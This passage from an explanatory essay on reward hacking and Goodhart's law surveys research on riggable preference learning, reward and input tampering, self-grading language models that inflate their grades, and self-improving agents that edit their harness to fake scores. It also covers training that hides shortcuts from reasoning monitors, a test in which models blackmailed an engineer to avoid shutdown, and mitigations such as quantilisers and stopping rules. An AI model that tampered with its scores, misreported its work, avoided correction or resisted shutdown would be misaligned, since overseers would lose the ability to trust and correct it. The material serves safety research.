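| Father | Doctor | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father scores higher than asking the mother under both candidate rewards, 10 to 9 under one and 1 to 0 under the other. But a child who maximises the reward it ends up with will ask the mother, because that gives it 9 rather than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, but that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads to one. A system that learns Bob's preferences by asking him at the end also has a riggable process, since it can determine what he will prefer by then.

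Some unriggable processes are also easy to abuse. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it gets the point if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap the rewards, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

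The paper tested these problems in a small simulated world where the agent could walk to either parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope. In one version both parents would say "doctor", and the agent had enough experience to predict this. It avoided asking because, until it asked, the rules treated the two careers as equally likely to be right. It went straight to the money and counted half the banker's reward. It earned 4.9 by its own calculation but −0.1 by the doctor reward, under which it could have earned 0.9.

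*Learning and manipulating learning*, an informal account of the same results, shows that a procedure that sounds sensible can have this flaw. An AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and it can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. Suppose it has to work out which guard is truthful and, once certain, ask him and accept his answer. If death is easier to provide and the truthful guard would say "cake", the AI does better by never becoming quite certain, or by forcing the guard to say "death". Asking a random guard at once and believing him is a proper learning process, although the AI gets the wrong answer half the time.

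Armstrong and colleagues propose a repair that makes any process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. If it is told instead to maximise the reward that people would have written had they never switched it on, anything it writes is irrelevant. This is close to the natural-shift objective and shares its main weakness, which is that the agent has to ignore whatever people learn from dealing with it. The designers must also specify the hypothetical case in advance. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the repair makes it harder to correct a mistake later.

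An uninfluenceable process also does not stop the agent from influencing people. In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a reader imagines an agent whose reward is permanently fixed as the amount its teacher smiles. The agent cannot change that reward function, so the process meets the definition, but the agent still has an incentive to drug the teacher into smiling more.

### Rules for how preferences form

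Some researchers propose limits on how a system may change a person, rather than trying to identify the right version of her to satisfy. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider an assistant whose reward depends on its current instructions. If it adds up rewards across different instructions, it gains by persuading users to give it easier ones. Their remedy is an incomplete ranking, in which the assistant can compare two courses of action only if both involve the same instructions at the same times. It then has no consistent reason to steer users towards one instruction over another.

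The same idea could apply to outlooks, so that a system never ranked a future in which Bob had been converted above or below one in which he hadn't. Unlike the constrained objective, this one wouldn't forbid influence, so the system could still convert Bob by accident or for no particular reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say it remains unclear how to build such rankings into systems at scale.

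Their broader proposal is to judge an AI system by the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. This could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, because people who sign up with a personal trainer expect nudges they don't want at the time, while readers of a news service haven't agreed to anything similar. But people would have to agree on the standards first, and their views about what a good assistant does may change as they use one.

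Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints on a system that is trying to improve someone's well-being.

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The conflict between her urges, goals, identity and values, added up over time, stays below a limit |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, she doesn't regret what happened by more than a set amount |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay within a set distance of a baseline, both at each step and in total |
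| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences aren't expected to grow |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open |

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob, the contented conspiracy theorist, has no regrets. The other constraints partly compensate for this. If the theories are false, converting him violates epistemic integrity, whereas nudging Diana to exercise needn't mislead her. The epistemic integrity constraint therefore distinguishes the two cases using information that their ratings don't contain. It wouldn't help with changes of taste or value that involve no factual mistake, and Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreement from it.

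The definition of bounded influence has a gap because it compares the person's average expected preferences under the system's policy with the average under the baseline. Suppose a system tosses a coin to decide whether to push a moderate voter hard to the left or hard to the right. On a simple left-right scale, her average expected position stays the same, so the measured influence is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would detect the change because it compares the full range of possible outcomes.

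The size of each limit is open, and so is the choice of baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for a teaching system might be a human tutor instead of no intervention. They also concede that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when someone's preferences are already developing harmfully, as in addiction. The rule that protects Bob would require a system to keep an addict's preferences close to what they would have been without it, so the addict would go on wanting the drug.

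## When the score itself is altered

A system that changes its raters still has to win their approval, but one that can reach the computer storing the ratings can enter better ones itself. This is an example of reward tampering, which means raising a score by interfering with the process that produces it. An older name, wireheading, comes from experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats became addicted to pressing the button that delivered the current and forgot to eat and sleep.

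Tampering, which means altering the score itself, is one kind of reward hacking. A university department would be tampering if it raised its publication count by editing the database of publications, which would make the count false. Splitting one study into three papers also raises the count, but the count is still accurate. Choosing a better count helps with splitting but not with tampering, since the department could edit the better count too.

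### The reward function and its inputs

A reward function is usually a computer program that takes information about the world as input. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the program from tampering with its input. Suppose a self-driving car gets a reward for reaching an address. It could rewrite the program so that every location counts as the address, or exploit a fault in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived.

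Their main example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks, so at each step the intended reward is 1 for each diamond in the area and −1 for each rock. In one version, the reward program starts with these two values swapped, and walking past a user corrects them. The grid also contains two switches, one that flips the reward for rocks between −1 and 1 and one that does the same for diamonds. Suppose there is one rock and one diamond.

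| What the agent does | Reward it receives per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user and the switches, then delivers the rock | 1 | −1 |
| Passes the user, then delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Steps on the diamond switch, then delivers both | 2 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the reward it will receive steps on the switch if it has enough time left to make the extra work worthwhile.

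In another version, the program is correct and nobody can change it, but its only information about the goal area comes from the agent's camera, which covers four squares. The agent can cover parts of the camera's view with fake diamonds, like taping pictures to the lens. After placing four fakes, it walks to the goal area and collects the maximum reward without delivering anything.

Everitt and colleagues apply the same test to both versions. An agent has a reason to cause an event if it can do so and the event increases the reward it receives. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects, and look for routes from the agent's actions to its rewards. The designers want a route in which the action changes the world and the world determines the reward. The switches add a route through the reward function, and the fake diamonds add one through the camera. The agent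 has no incentive to tamper unless one of these added routes exists, and it may have none even then, for instance if the program already gives every situation the maximum reward.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

The agent has no reason to step on the switch if it judges its plans by the reward function it has now. Write sₜ for the state of the world at step t and Rₜ for the reward function in force at that step. At step k, an ordinary agent chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

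Rₖ₊₁(sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ₊₂(sₖ₊₂) + …

Under current-reward-function optimisation, it maximises

Rₖ(sₖ₊₁) + Rₖ(sₖ₊₂) + …

The agent can't change Rₖ, which is already in force when it acts. It can change the later functions, but the high scores they would give no longer count in favour of a plan.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give the example of a chess program with a faulty text interface. The program can type a command instead of a move and replace its scoring rule with one that always returns 1. Suppose it scores 0.6 per step by playing chess, and counts each step 0.9 times as much as the one before. Continuing to play is then worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If it replaced the rule, it would stop trying to win, and suppose it would then score 0.1 per step by the original rule. Replacing the rule is worth 10 by the new rule,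 the highest possible total, but only 1 by the original one. A program that chooses by its current rule therefore keeps playing chess.

The paper proves that such an agent never changes itself in a way that is harmful by its original rule. Suppose its first policy is the best possible by that rule, and the agent considers switching to a policy that would do worse in some situation it might meet. Keeping the first policy has a higher expected score, so switching can't be the best choice. Any policy the agent does switch to is therefore as good as the first, and the same argument applies to the next switch.

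The proof also requires the agent to predict the effects of modifying itself. An agent that judges by its current rule but assumes it will keep acting as before is indifferent to self-modification, so it might damage its own code by accident.

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, compared agents that seek reward, a fixed goal, correct predictions or knowledge, and asked whether each would modify itself to its own detriment. According to the 2016 paper, they also discussed a way of valuing the future equivalent to the one in that paper's theorem. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Schmidhuber was the first to meet the problem, in 2007, while designing a program that could rewrite any part of its own code. His solution was to have the program score simulated futures by its current reward function.

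### Protecting a mistake

An agent that protects its reward function will also protect a bad one. In the grid, the agent starts with a reward for rocks. If it foresees that passing the user would make it deliver diamonds later, it avoids the user and delivers the rock.

Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its current reward function will guide all its later choices, even if someone is about to change it. This agent has no incentive to avoid the user or step on a switch. It passes the user, receives the correction and delivers the diamond. But it also has no incentive to protect its reward function from accidents, so designers must decide whether they are more worried about accidents or mistakes they can't correct. The agent may also waste effort by pushing rocks into the goal area and then clearing them out after the correction.

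Neither version has a reason to seek the correction. An agent with the kind of uninfluenceable learning process Armstrong and colleagues describe would immediately ask the user which reward function is right, if it knew it could trust the user.

The argument also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through what the agent does. If other people can read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

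Applying the idea requires an agent that can simulate its plans and score the results. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, say this is easiest when the agent knows its reward function. Many learning algorithms instead reinforce whatever came before a high reward, however the reward came about.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adapted the idea to ordinary learners. When an agent gets a reward that differs from what it predicted, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. It then scores both copies by the agent's current estimates and discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower. In one test, a switch changes the reward for rocks from −1 to 10, though the designers still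 want diamonds. The ordinary learner exploited the switch, while the agent using the method did about as well as one trained on the true reward. Results were similar in three other gridworlds and with three simulated robots.

The safeguard works only if the agent's estimates are sound before it finds the loophole, so the researchers first trained the agent on data without hacking. For the gridworlds, they built versions with the loophole removed, which is possible only if someone already knows about it. For the robots, data from random movements were enough, because these movements were unlikely to trigger the fault.

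### Faking the inputs

Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't stop an agent from faking what its camera sees. The function scores the camera's image, so a picture of a diamond can get the same score as a real diamond without any change to the function.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine an agent that can program a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses. Since the reward arrives through its senses, a reward-seeking agent sets the box to report the maximum reward of 1.

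This holds even if the agent isn't certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability that it does and r the average reward for honest work. Trying to use the box is worth at least p per step. Suppose, generously, that honest work would earn the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. Honest work is then worth

pr + (1 − p).

This is less than p when p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.6, the agent uses the box by the time it is about 71 percent sure that there is one.

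A prediction-seeking agent also uses the delusion box, because the box lets it feed itself predictable inputs. A knowledge-seeking agent, however, avoids constant use of the box, because it hides the world the agent is trying to learn about. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can damage the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with the box already gets the maximum reward, so it only has to stay intact, and it can behave exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival.

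As a remedy, Bill Hibbard proposed calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent with fake diamonds on its lens may still keep track of the real ones, because it needs to predict what it will see if the fakes come off. Everitt and colleagues show that this can remove the incentive to fake inputs, but only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. They also consider isolating or encrypting the reward process, but don't expect this to work indefinitely, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences.

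The tests by Opryshko and colleagues include a garden in which a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. Their agent learned to water the real tomatoes, but it scored its plans using a model of the garden that the researchers had given it, which didn't include the illusion. So the result doesn't show that an agent could see through the illusion by itself.

An agent can also learn to tamper when tampering isn't its best policy. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) gave simulated agents artificial needs, such as seeing new views and picking things up, and rewarded them for meeting these needs as well as for solving a task. Metoyer searched for settings that helped agents learn, testing 120 chosen at random and 120 chosen by an optimisation algorithm. With the best setting the algorithm found, agents that had to find a key and unlock a door averaged about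 83 percent success over training. Metoyer then added a free action that reset every need to zero. Average success fell to about 14 percent, lower than for agents without artificial needs.

The reset changes the needs that the reward function takes as input, so it is a form of input tampering. Its benefit is small because the agent can get at most about 0.64 in reward from its needs in an episode. In an earlier experiment with a hand-designed reward, Metoyer's agents learned to press the reset and stopped solving the task, even though solving it was the best policy under that reward. This is probably because the reset gives reward immediately, while solving the task takes a long series of correct moves. Someone who analyses only the best policy can miss this kind of failure. The search didn't detect it either, because the reset wasn't available when it compared the settings.

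### Models that grade their own work

Developers increasingly train language models using the models' judgements of their own answers. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) examines what happens when a model's grade for its own work is also its reward.

The argument starts with a short proof in which rewards lie between 0 and 1. One action, w, is always available and always brings a reward of 1. Honest work brings an average reward of at most r, where r < 1. Each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, where 0 ≤ γ < 1.

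An agent that always chooses w earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

No policy can earn more, since no step pays more than 1. If the agent instead works honestly for one step and then does as well as possible, it earns at most

r + γ/(1 − γ).

Choosing w is therefore better by at least

1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) − r = 1 − r,

which is greater than zero. So the best policy never includes honest work, however much or little the agent values the future. With r at 0.8 and γ at 0.9, choosing w throughout earns 10, while a single honest step reduces the total to 9.8 or less.

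The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. If w sometimes failed, or if people noticed w and switched the agent off, honest work might be better. The assumptions fit a self-grading model well, because it can always give itself full marks, whatever it has written.

Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news stories in one sentence. They scored the summaries with a standard measure of word overlap with a reference text. Each training run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions.

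| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external check |
| Honest | Yes | An external check |
| Self-grade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The honest and self-grade conditions used the same instructions, so any difference between them comes from whether the grade controls the reward.

On summaries, the self-grade condition brought the reward to about 0.95, while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, Llama's reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it didn't. More than half of the inflation was therefore overconfidence that the models showed without any reward for it, and giving them control of the reward added about 0.37.

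Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20 in the self-grade condition. When the grades didn't count, it was close to zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic, where right and wrong are clear. Mistral still got 75 percent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and tamper with its grades at the same time.

Even the external reward produced a summary overlap of only 0.20, so a score of 0.05 doesn't mean that one summary in twenty was good. Accuracy is low because once a model gives nearly every summary full marks, the reward no longer distinguishes good summaries from bad ones, and the model can't learn from it how to summarise.

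The models didn't have to discover how to tamper, because the experiment gave them control of the grade. The experiment shows how training changes their use of that control, but not whether a model would try to obtain it. Africa and Ting also warn that separating grades from rewards may not be enough for more capable models. If a model knew that its grades would influence whether a company released it, it could have a reason to inflate them even if they didn't affect its reward.

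### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some AI agents now improve themselves by rewriting the software around the language model. This software, called a harness, gives the model its tools, runs it on tasks, scores the results and selects which version to keep. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives an example in which most of a proposed change is harmless, but two lines replace the agent's measured accuracy with 1.0 before the harness saves the score.

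Wang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to check published records from five systems. Four of the systems rewrite their own harnesses, and the fifth, ScientistOne, carries out research and edits its own workspace.

| System | Iterations with at least one flagged edit | Flagged edits per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 |
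| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

The edits in these records have no verified labels, so the researchers measured the auditor's accuracy on planted edits. Another model wrote these in pairs, one tampering and one harmless, with the same apparent purpose and at the same place in the code. Luna found 74.9 percent of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless ones.

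The false alarm rate applies to each edit, while the percentages in the table apply to whole iterations, which can contain many edits. If an iteration contains only harmless edits, and the auditor wrongly flags each with a probability of 6.3 percent, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18 percent with three edits and 73 percent with twenty. These figures are close to the results for AFlow and HyperAgents, so false alarms alone could in principle account for both.

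False alarms probably don't account for all the reported tampering. The planted harmless edits closely resembled tampering, so ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms. The auditor also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, which would make the reported rates too low. The researchers modelled the planted edits on real cases they had identified by hand, so some tampering does occur. But the audit can't establish how common it is, or whether ADAS tampers more than AFlow or just makes larger changes.

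The paper's definition of tampering is also broad. It covers false scores, missing components, wrongly attributed results and unauthorised access. It doesn't require an intention to cheat or any benefit to the agent, so a careless record-keeping bug can count. For AFlow, 48 percent of the flagged edits concerned where results came from. For HyperAgents, 59 percent were in the code that evaluates the agent, which is closer to the usual meaning of reward tampering.

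In HyperAgents and DGM, some flagged edits from the first ten iterations were still in the ancestry of the final best agent after 80 to 100 iterations. Those final agents carried an average of 5.2 flagged edits in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM. If a change makes an agent look better than it is, the harness is more likely to keep that agent and build on it. However, long histories also give the auditor more opportunities for false alarms.

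GPT-5.6 Sol was a more accurate auditor. It found 86.7 percent of the planted tampering, but it wrongly flagged 9.3 percent of the harmless edits, and the test run would have cost about $244, compared with $8 for Luna. A small model that the researchers trained for the job found 83.4 percent of the tampering but also flagged 81.2 percent of the harmless edits.

Agents also interfere with tests that other people wrote. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents disabled checks in the code, leaked the correct answers or falsified intermediate results.

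### Indicators spoiled by training

Developers also watch measures that they don't intend to maximise. For example, many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and this text sometimes reveals that a model is taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. If training penalises the model for such remarks, the text becomes less useful as a warning.

Suppose a model takes shortcuts on 40 of 100 tasks and mentions 30 of them in its reasoning. Engineers then penalise it for every shortcut it mentions. After this training, it still takes 40 shortcuts but mentions only 10. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would mistake this for a large improvement.

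In this example, the penalty has weakened the connection between what the model writes and what it does, though nobody has altered the text or the tool for reading it. Coaching weakens the connection between a pupil's test score and their knowledge in much the same way.

Training can spoil a behavioural test in a similar way. In an Anthropic test that put models in fictional ethical dilemmas, some models took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to reduce this behaviour in older Claude models. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The test still scored responses the same way, but a good score was now weaker evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. The safety data that Williams and colleagues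 mixed into their chatbot's training had a similar effect.

Other training data worked better. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. The person faced the dilemma in those examples, not the model, so the model couldn't have done well on the test just by repeating what it had learned in similar cases. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. The separate audits could distinguish these methods because the developers hadn't trained the model on cases like those in the audits.

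## Revising the measure or stopping short of the maximum

When an audit kept separate from training shows that a measure has stopped working, designers can change the measure or optimise it less strongly. Researchers have developed procedures with proofs for both responses, but most of the proofs assume that the true goal and the options stay the same while the procedure runs.

### Replacing the proxy at intervals

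In the example of happiness and beauty, the optimiser pursues one proxy forever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a version in which a person regularly observes the state of the world and either gives the optimiser a new proxy or switches it off.

This doesn't help by itself, because between two inspections the robot might destroy much of an unmeasured feature for a tiny gain in a measured one. The only plan sure to do no harm is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an unmeasured feature only when doing so allows more of a measured one.

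The person then chooses the proxy by sensitivity, the extra true utility from a feature divided by the extra cost of providing it:

sensitivity of feature i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

If the proxy consists of the most sensitive features, small increases in it also raise true utility. Larger changes may alter which features are the most sensitive, so the robot must not change the world faster than the person can update the proxy. Under a stricter rule, the proxy contains only the most sensitive feature and the least sensitive one, and the robot holds everything else constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this rule converges to the best feasible state.

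In their recommender system example, all four features count equally and the squares of their values can add up to at most 100, so the smallest feature is always the most sensitive. Suppose each round lasts until the robot finds the best split between the two features in its proxy.

| Proxy for the round | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
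| Revenue and diversity | 5.48 | 2 | 5.48 | 6 | 18.95 |
| Engagement quality and well-being | 5.48 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.90 |
| Revenue and engagement quality | 5 | 5 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.95 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Four rounds reach the best possible total. From the same start, a permanent proxy of revenue and engagement quality ended at 14.1.

But the second round requires measuring community well-being, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves describe as extremely challenging. Neth objects that the rule needs the measurements that a proxy was meant to avoid. Designers must be able to measure every feature, since any of them may enter the proxy, and they must know how much true utility each one adds. The robot must also keep certain features constant, even though nobody may be able to measure them. The proof also relies on Compactness, an assumption Neth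 considers too restrictive.

The objection is strongest against the full guarantee. A head teacher who can't say what music is worth may still know that another hour of music would do more good than another hour of exam practice. Judgements like this can improve a proxy without making it converge to anything. Neth accepts that changing proxies sometimes avoids the failure.

The proof also assumes that the robot can undo its earlier changes. In the second round, well-being falls from 6 to 4.47. If that proved to be a mistake, a later round could raise it again, unless the community had already broken up. If the service changes what its users value, each new proxy will suit the users the service has already changed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy. The agent in the rocks and diamonds grid did interfere, by avoiding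 the user.

Engineers who train a model on human ratings can revise their proxy, the reward model, by retraining it on ratings of the model's latest answers. Suppose the first ratings cover answers of 50 to 200 words, and the longer ones scored higher. Optimisation then produces 1,000-word answers. The first ratings contain no evidence about answers that long, but new ratings will show that people dislike them.

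*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) suggests collecting more data only when the remaining uncertainty about the true reward starts to matter, though it leaves most of this to future work. New ratings correct the reward model only if the raters still judge by the standards that count. If a system has already turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he will approve of that change when he gives new ratings. Even when nobody's tastes change, retraining may settle on a model that is stable but not optimal, as it did with the biased coin.

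### Using several proxies at once

Designers can also use several proxies and require a good score on all of them. Neth mentions that machine learning researchers do this with sets of reward models.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Peculiar | 10 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

The peculiar answer has the higher average score, but the ordinary one ranks first if only the lowest score counts. Using the lowest score helps when the models make different mistakes, because a bad answer then succeeds only if every model scores it too highly.

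It doesn't help with a feature that every proxy omits, which is Neth's main reservation. The argument about lower bounds still applies there. As in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment with medical rubrics, adding judges using the same list doesn't reveal what the list leaves out.

One change can also shift every proxy together. If three reward models learn from the same users, a system that changes those users changes what all three will learn next. An agent that tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera corrupts the input to every reward function that uses the camera image.

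### Stopping before the true reward falls

If nobody can find a better proxy, optimising the existing one for less time may avoid most of the harm. Knowing when to stop is difficult without seeing the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from the geometry of reinforcement learning.

A policy can be described by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. Every policy is therefore a point in a region with flat sides, and every reward function is a direction in which total reward rises at a constant rate.

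In a two-dimensional example set in a room, the true reward is the distance east, x, and the proxy is x + y, where y is the distance north. The proxy rises fastest towards the north-east, at 45 degrees to the direction in which the true reward rises fastest. The walls limit 2x + y to at most 12 and y to at most 8. Training starts at (1, 1) and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

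| Position | True reward | Proxy | Proxy gained per metre on the way there |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the start | 1 | 2 | |
| (4, 4), the slanting wall | 4 | 8 | 1.41 |
| (2, 8), the far corner | 2 | 10 | 0.45 |

The proxy reward and the true reward both rise on the first stretch. At the wall, training can't continue north-east, so it moves north-west along the wall, where the proxy still rises but the true reward falls. The proxy's gain per metre also drops, and designers can observe that drop without knowing the true reward.

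Let θ be the largest angle that they think could separate the proxy from the true reward. The rule is to stop when

proxy gained per metre < sin(θ) × (the gain per metre in the proxy's own direction).

With θ at 45 degrees, the threshold is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, so training stops at the wall. A low gain per metre means the path has turned far from the proxy's direction. Once that turn and θ add up to more than 90 degrees, at least one possible true reward is falling.

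Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the gain per metre never rises along the path, this stopping point has the best worst case over all the true rewards that θ allows. The rule is pessimistic because the true reward may be better than the worst case. In the example, it could be the distance north, which is also 45 degrees from the proxy, and continuing to the corner would then have raised that distance from 4 to 8.

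The researchers tested the rule in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. They paired random true rewards with proxies at various distances from them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments without the rule. The rule prevented every such fall, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. That is a large loss for general use, since about four runs in five had no fall to prevent, and the researchers recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. Falls were milder for agents that planned less far ahead, though short horizons can cause other harms.

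The guarantee depends on the angle θ. If the designers in the example had believed the angle was at most 15 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.37, and training would have continued to the corner. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from occasional expert judgements of the true reward. But Maier and colleagues think nobody can describe the gap between a general-purpose AI's measure and its goal precisely enough to find the breaking point. They conclude that developers need a limit on optimisation that doesn't depend on finding that point.

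Neth's looser rule, which he calls "chill optimization", requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse. Designers maximise the best proxy they have, stop when true utility starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. This may not lead to the best state, and true utility may fall from the first step. A decline can also be hard to detect because some effects take years to appear. Even when designers detect one, they may not know whether the proxy caused it. For example, a school's results may get worse because of a new syllabus or because a local employer closed.

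OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, when it withdrew the flattering update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. It could do so because it still had the previous version. But restoring the old model doesn't undo what users did on the new one's advice. Likewise, a town that stops draining a marsh after the first flood doesn't get back the marsh it has already drained.

Karwowski and colleagues' proof assumes that the walls and the reward directions stay fixed. If moving along a wall closed off part of the room, stopping at (4, 4) would still prevent the later loss, but designers who went past that point might be unable to return. If the true reward depends on which policy is in use, it no longer has a single direction, so no angle describes its distance from the proxy.

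### Choosing at random from the better options

Quantilisers limit how far a system can depart from known behaviour. Jessica Taylor proposed them while a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which introduces her work, gives the example of a system that trades on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser starts with a base distribution, such as how often human traders use each of their plans. It ranks the plans by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q and chooses among those at random, in proportion to how common they are. With q = 1, it imitates the traders, and as q approaches zero, it chooses the highest-scoring plan they ever use.

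If traders choose plan a with probability D(a), a quantiliser chooses it with probability at most D(a)/q. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of plan a, which must never be negative. Then

expected cost ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × (expected cost of the base behaviour).

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common plans and one of them crashes the market, at a cost of 1. The expected cost of ordinary trading is then 0.001. In the worst case, the crashing plan also has the highest proxy score.

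| Rule | Chance of a crash, and so the expected cost |
|---|---|
| Imitate the traders | 0.001 |
| Quantilise with q = 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Quantilise with q = 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Maximise the proxy | 1 |

When q is 0.01, the expected harm equals its limit, 100 times that of the base. The designers need to know that dangerous plans are rare among the ones people use, but they don't need to know which plans are dangerous.

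*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows why the hidden part of a plan's value must be a harm. Suppose people use two plans equally often, one with a hidden harm of 100 and the other with a hidden benefit of 100. Ordinary behaviour then looks harmless on average, but if the harmful plan scores higher on the proxy, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 always chooses it. Carey proves that when hidden benefits have an upper limit, quantilising offers the best guarantee, though a high limit makes that guarantee weak. When hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only imitation offers any guarantee.

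He also tested quantilisers on three tasks with misleading proxies: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. Agents trained on the proxy alone gamed it in every task. The hopping robot, for example, was rewarded for leaning forward and learned to fall over. Quantilisers did better than these agents on all three tasks. Compared with imitation, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 did clearly better at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse at driving and pinball.

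Theory had predicted the best results on pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied. A shortage of data may partly explain why this did not happen. Carey had 3,835 demonstrations of hopping but only 380 of pinball, and a q of 0.01 leaves about four pinball games to learn from.

*Embedded Agency* asks where a trustworthy base distribution would come from and how to choose q. Lowering q seems to improve performance, but the risk grows until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. A quantiliser also has no particular reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds another agent.

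The limit can disappear when a system quantilises each choice in a series separately. Suppose a disaster requires the same action three times in a row, and people take that action one time in ten, independently at each step. They cause the disaster once in 1,000 attempts. A quantiliser that chooses among whole plans with q = 0.1 causes it at most once in 100. But if it quantilises each step separately and the action always scores highest, it takes the action every time and so always causes the disaster.

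Quantilising doesn't necessarily remove the tendency to keep options open either. Turner and Tadepalli include quantilisers among the decision rules they study. If the base distribution gives each of the three Pac-Man outcomes an equal chance, a quantiliser with q = 1/3 chooses only the best outcome, as a maximiser would. A base distribution in which extreme actions are very rare offers more protection.

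The 1/q limit has an advantage when the measure changes, because it applies to any hidden harm, including the harm of changing people's preferences. But it holds only if each action does the same harm however often the system takes it. Suppose 1 percent of drivers use a side street, which is never congested. A navigation app that quantilises with q = 0.01 may send everyone there. The base level of harm was zero, so the limit is also zero, but the street becomes congested when everyone uses it.

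### Penalising unfamiliar situations

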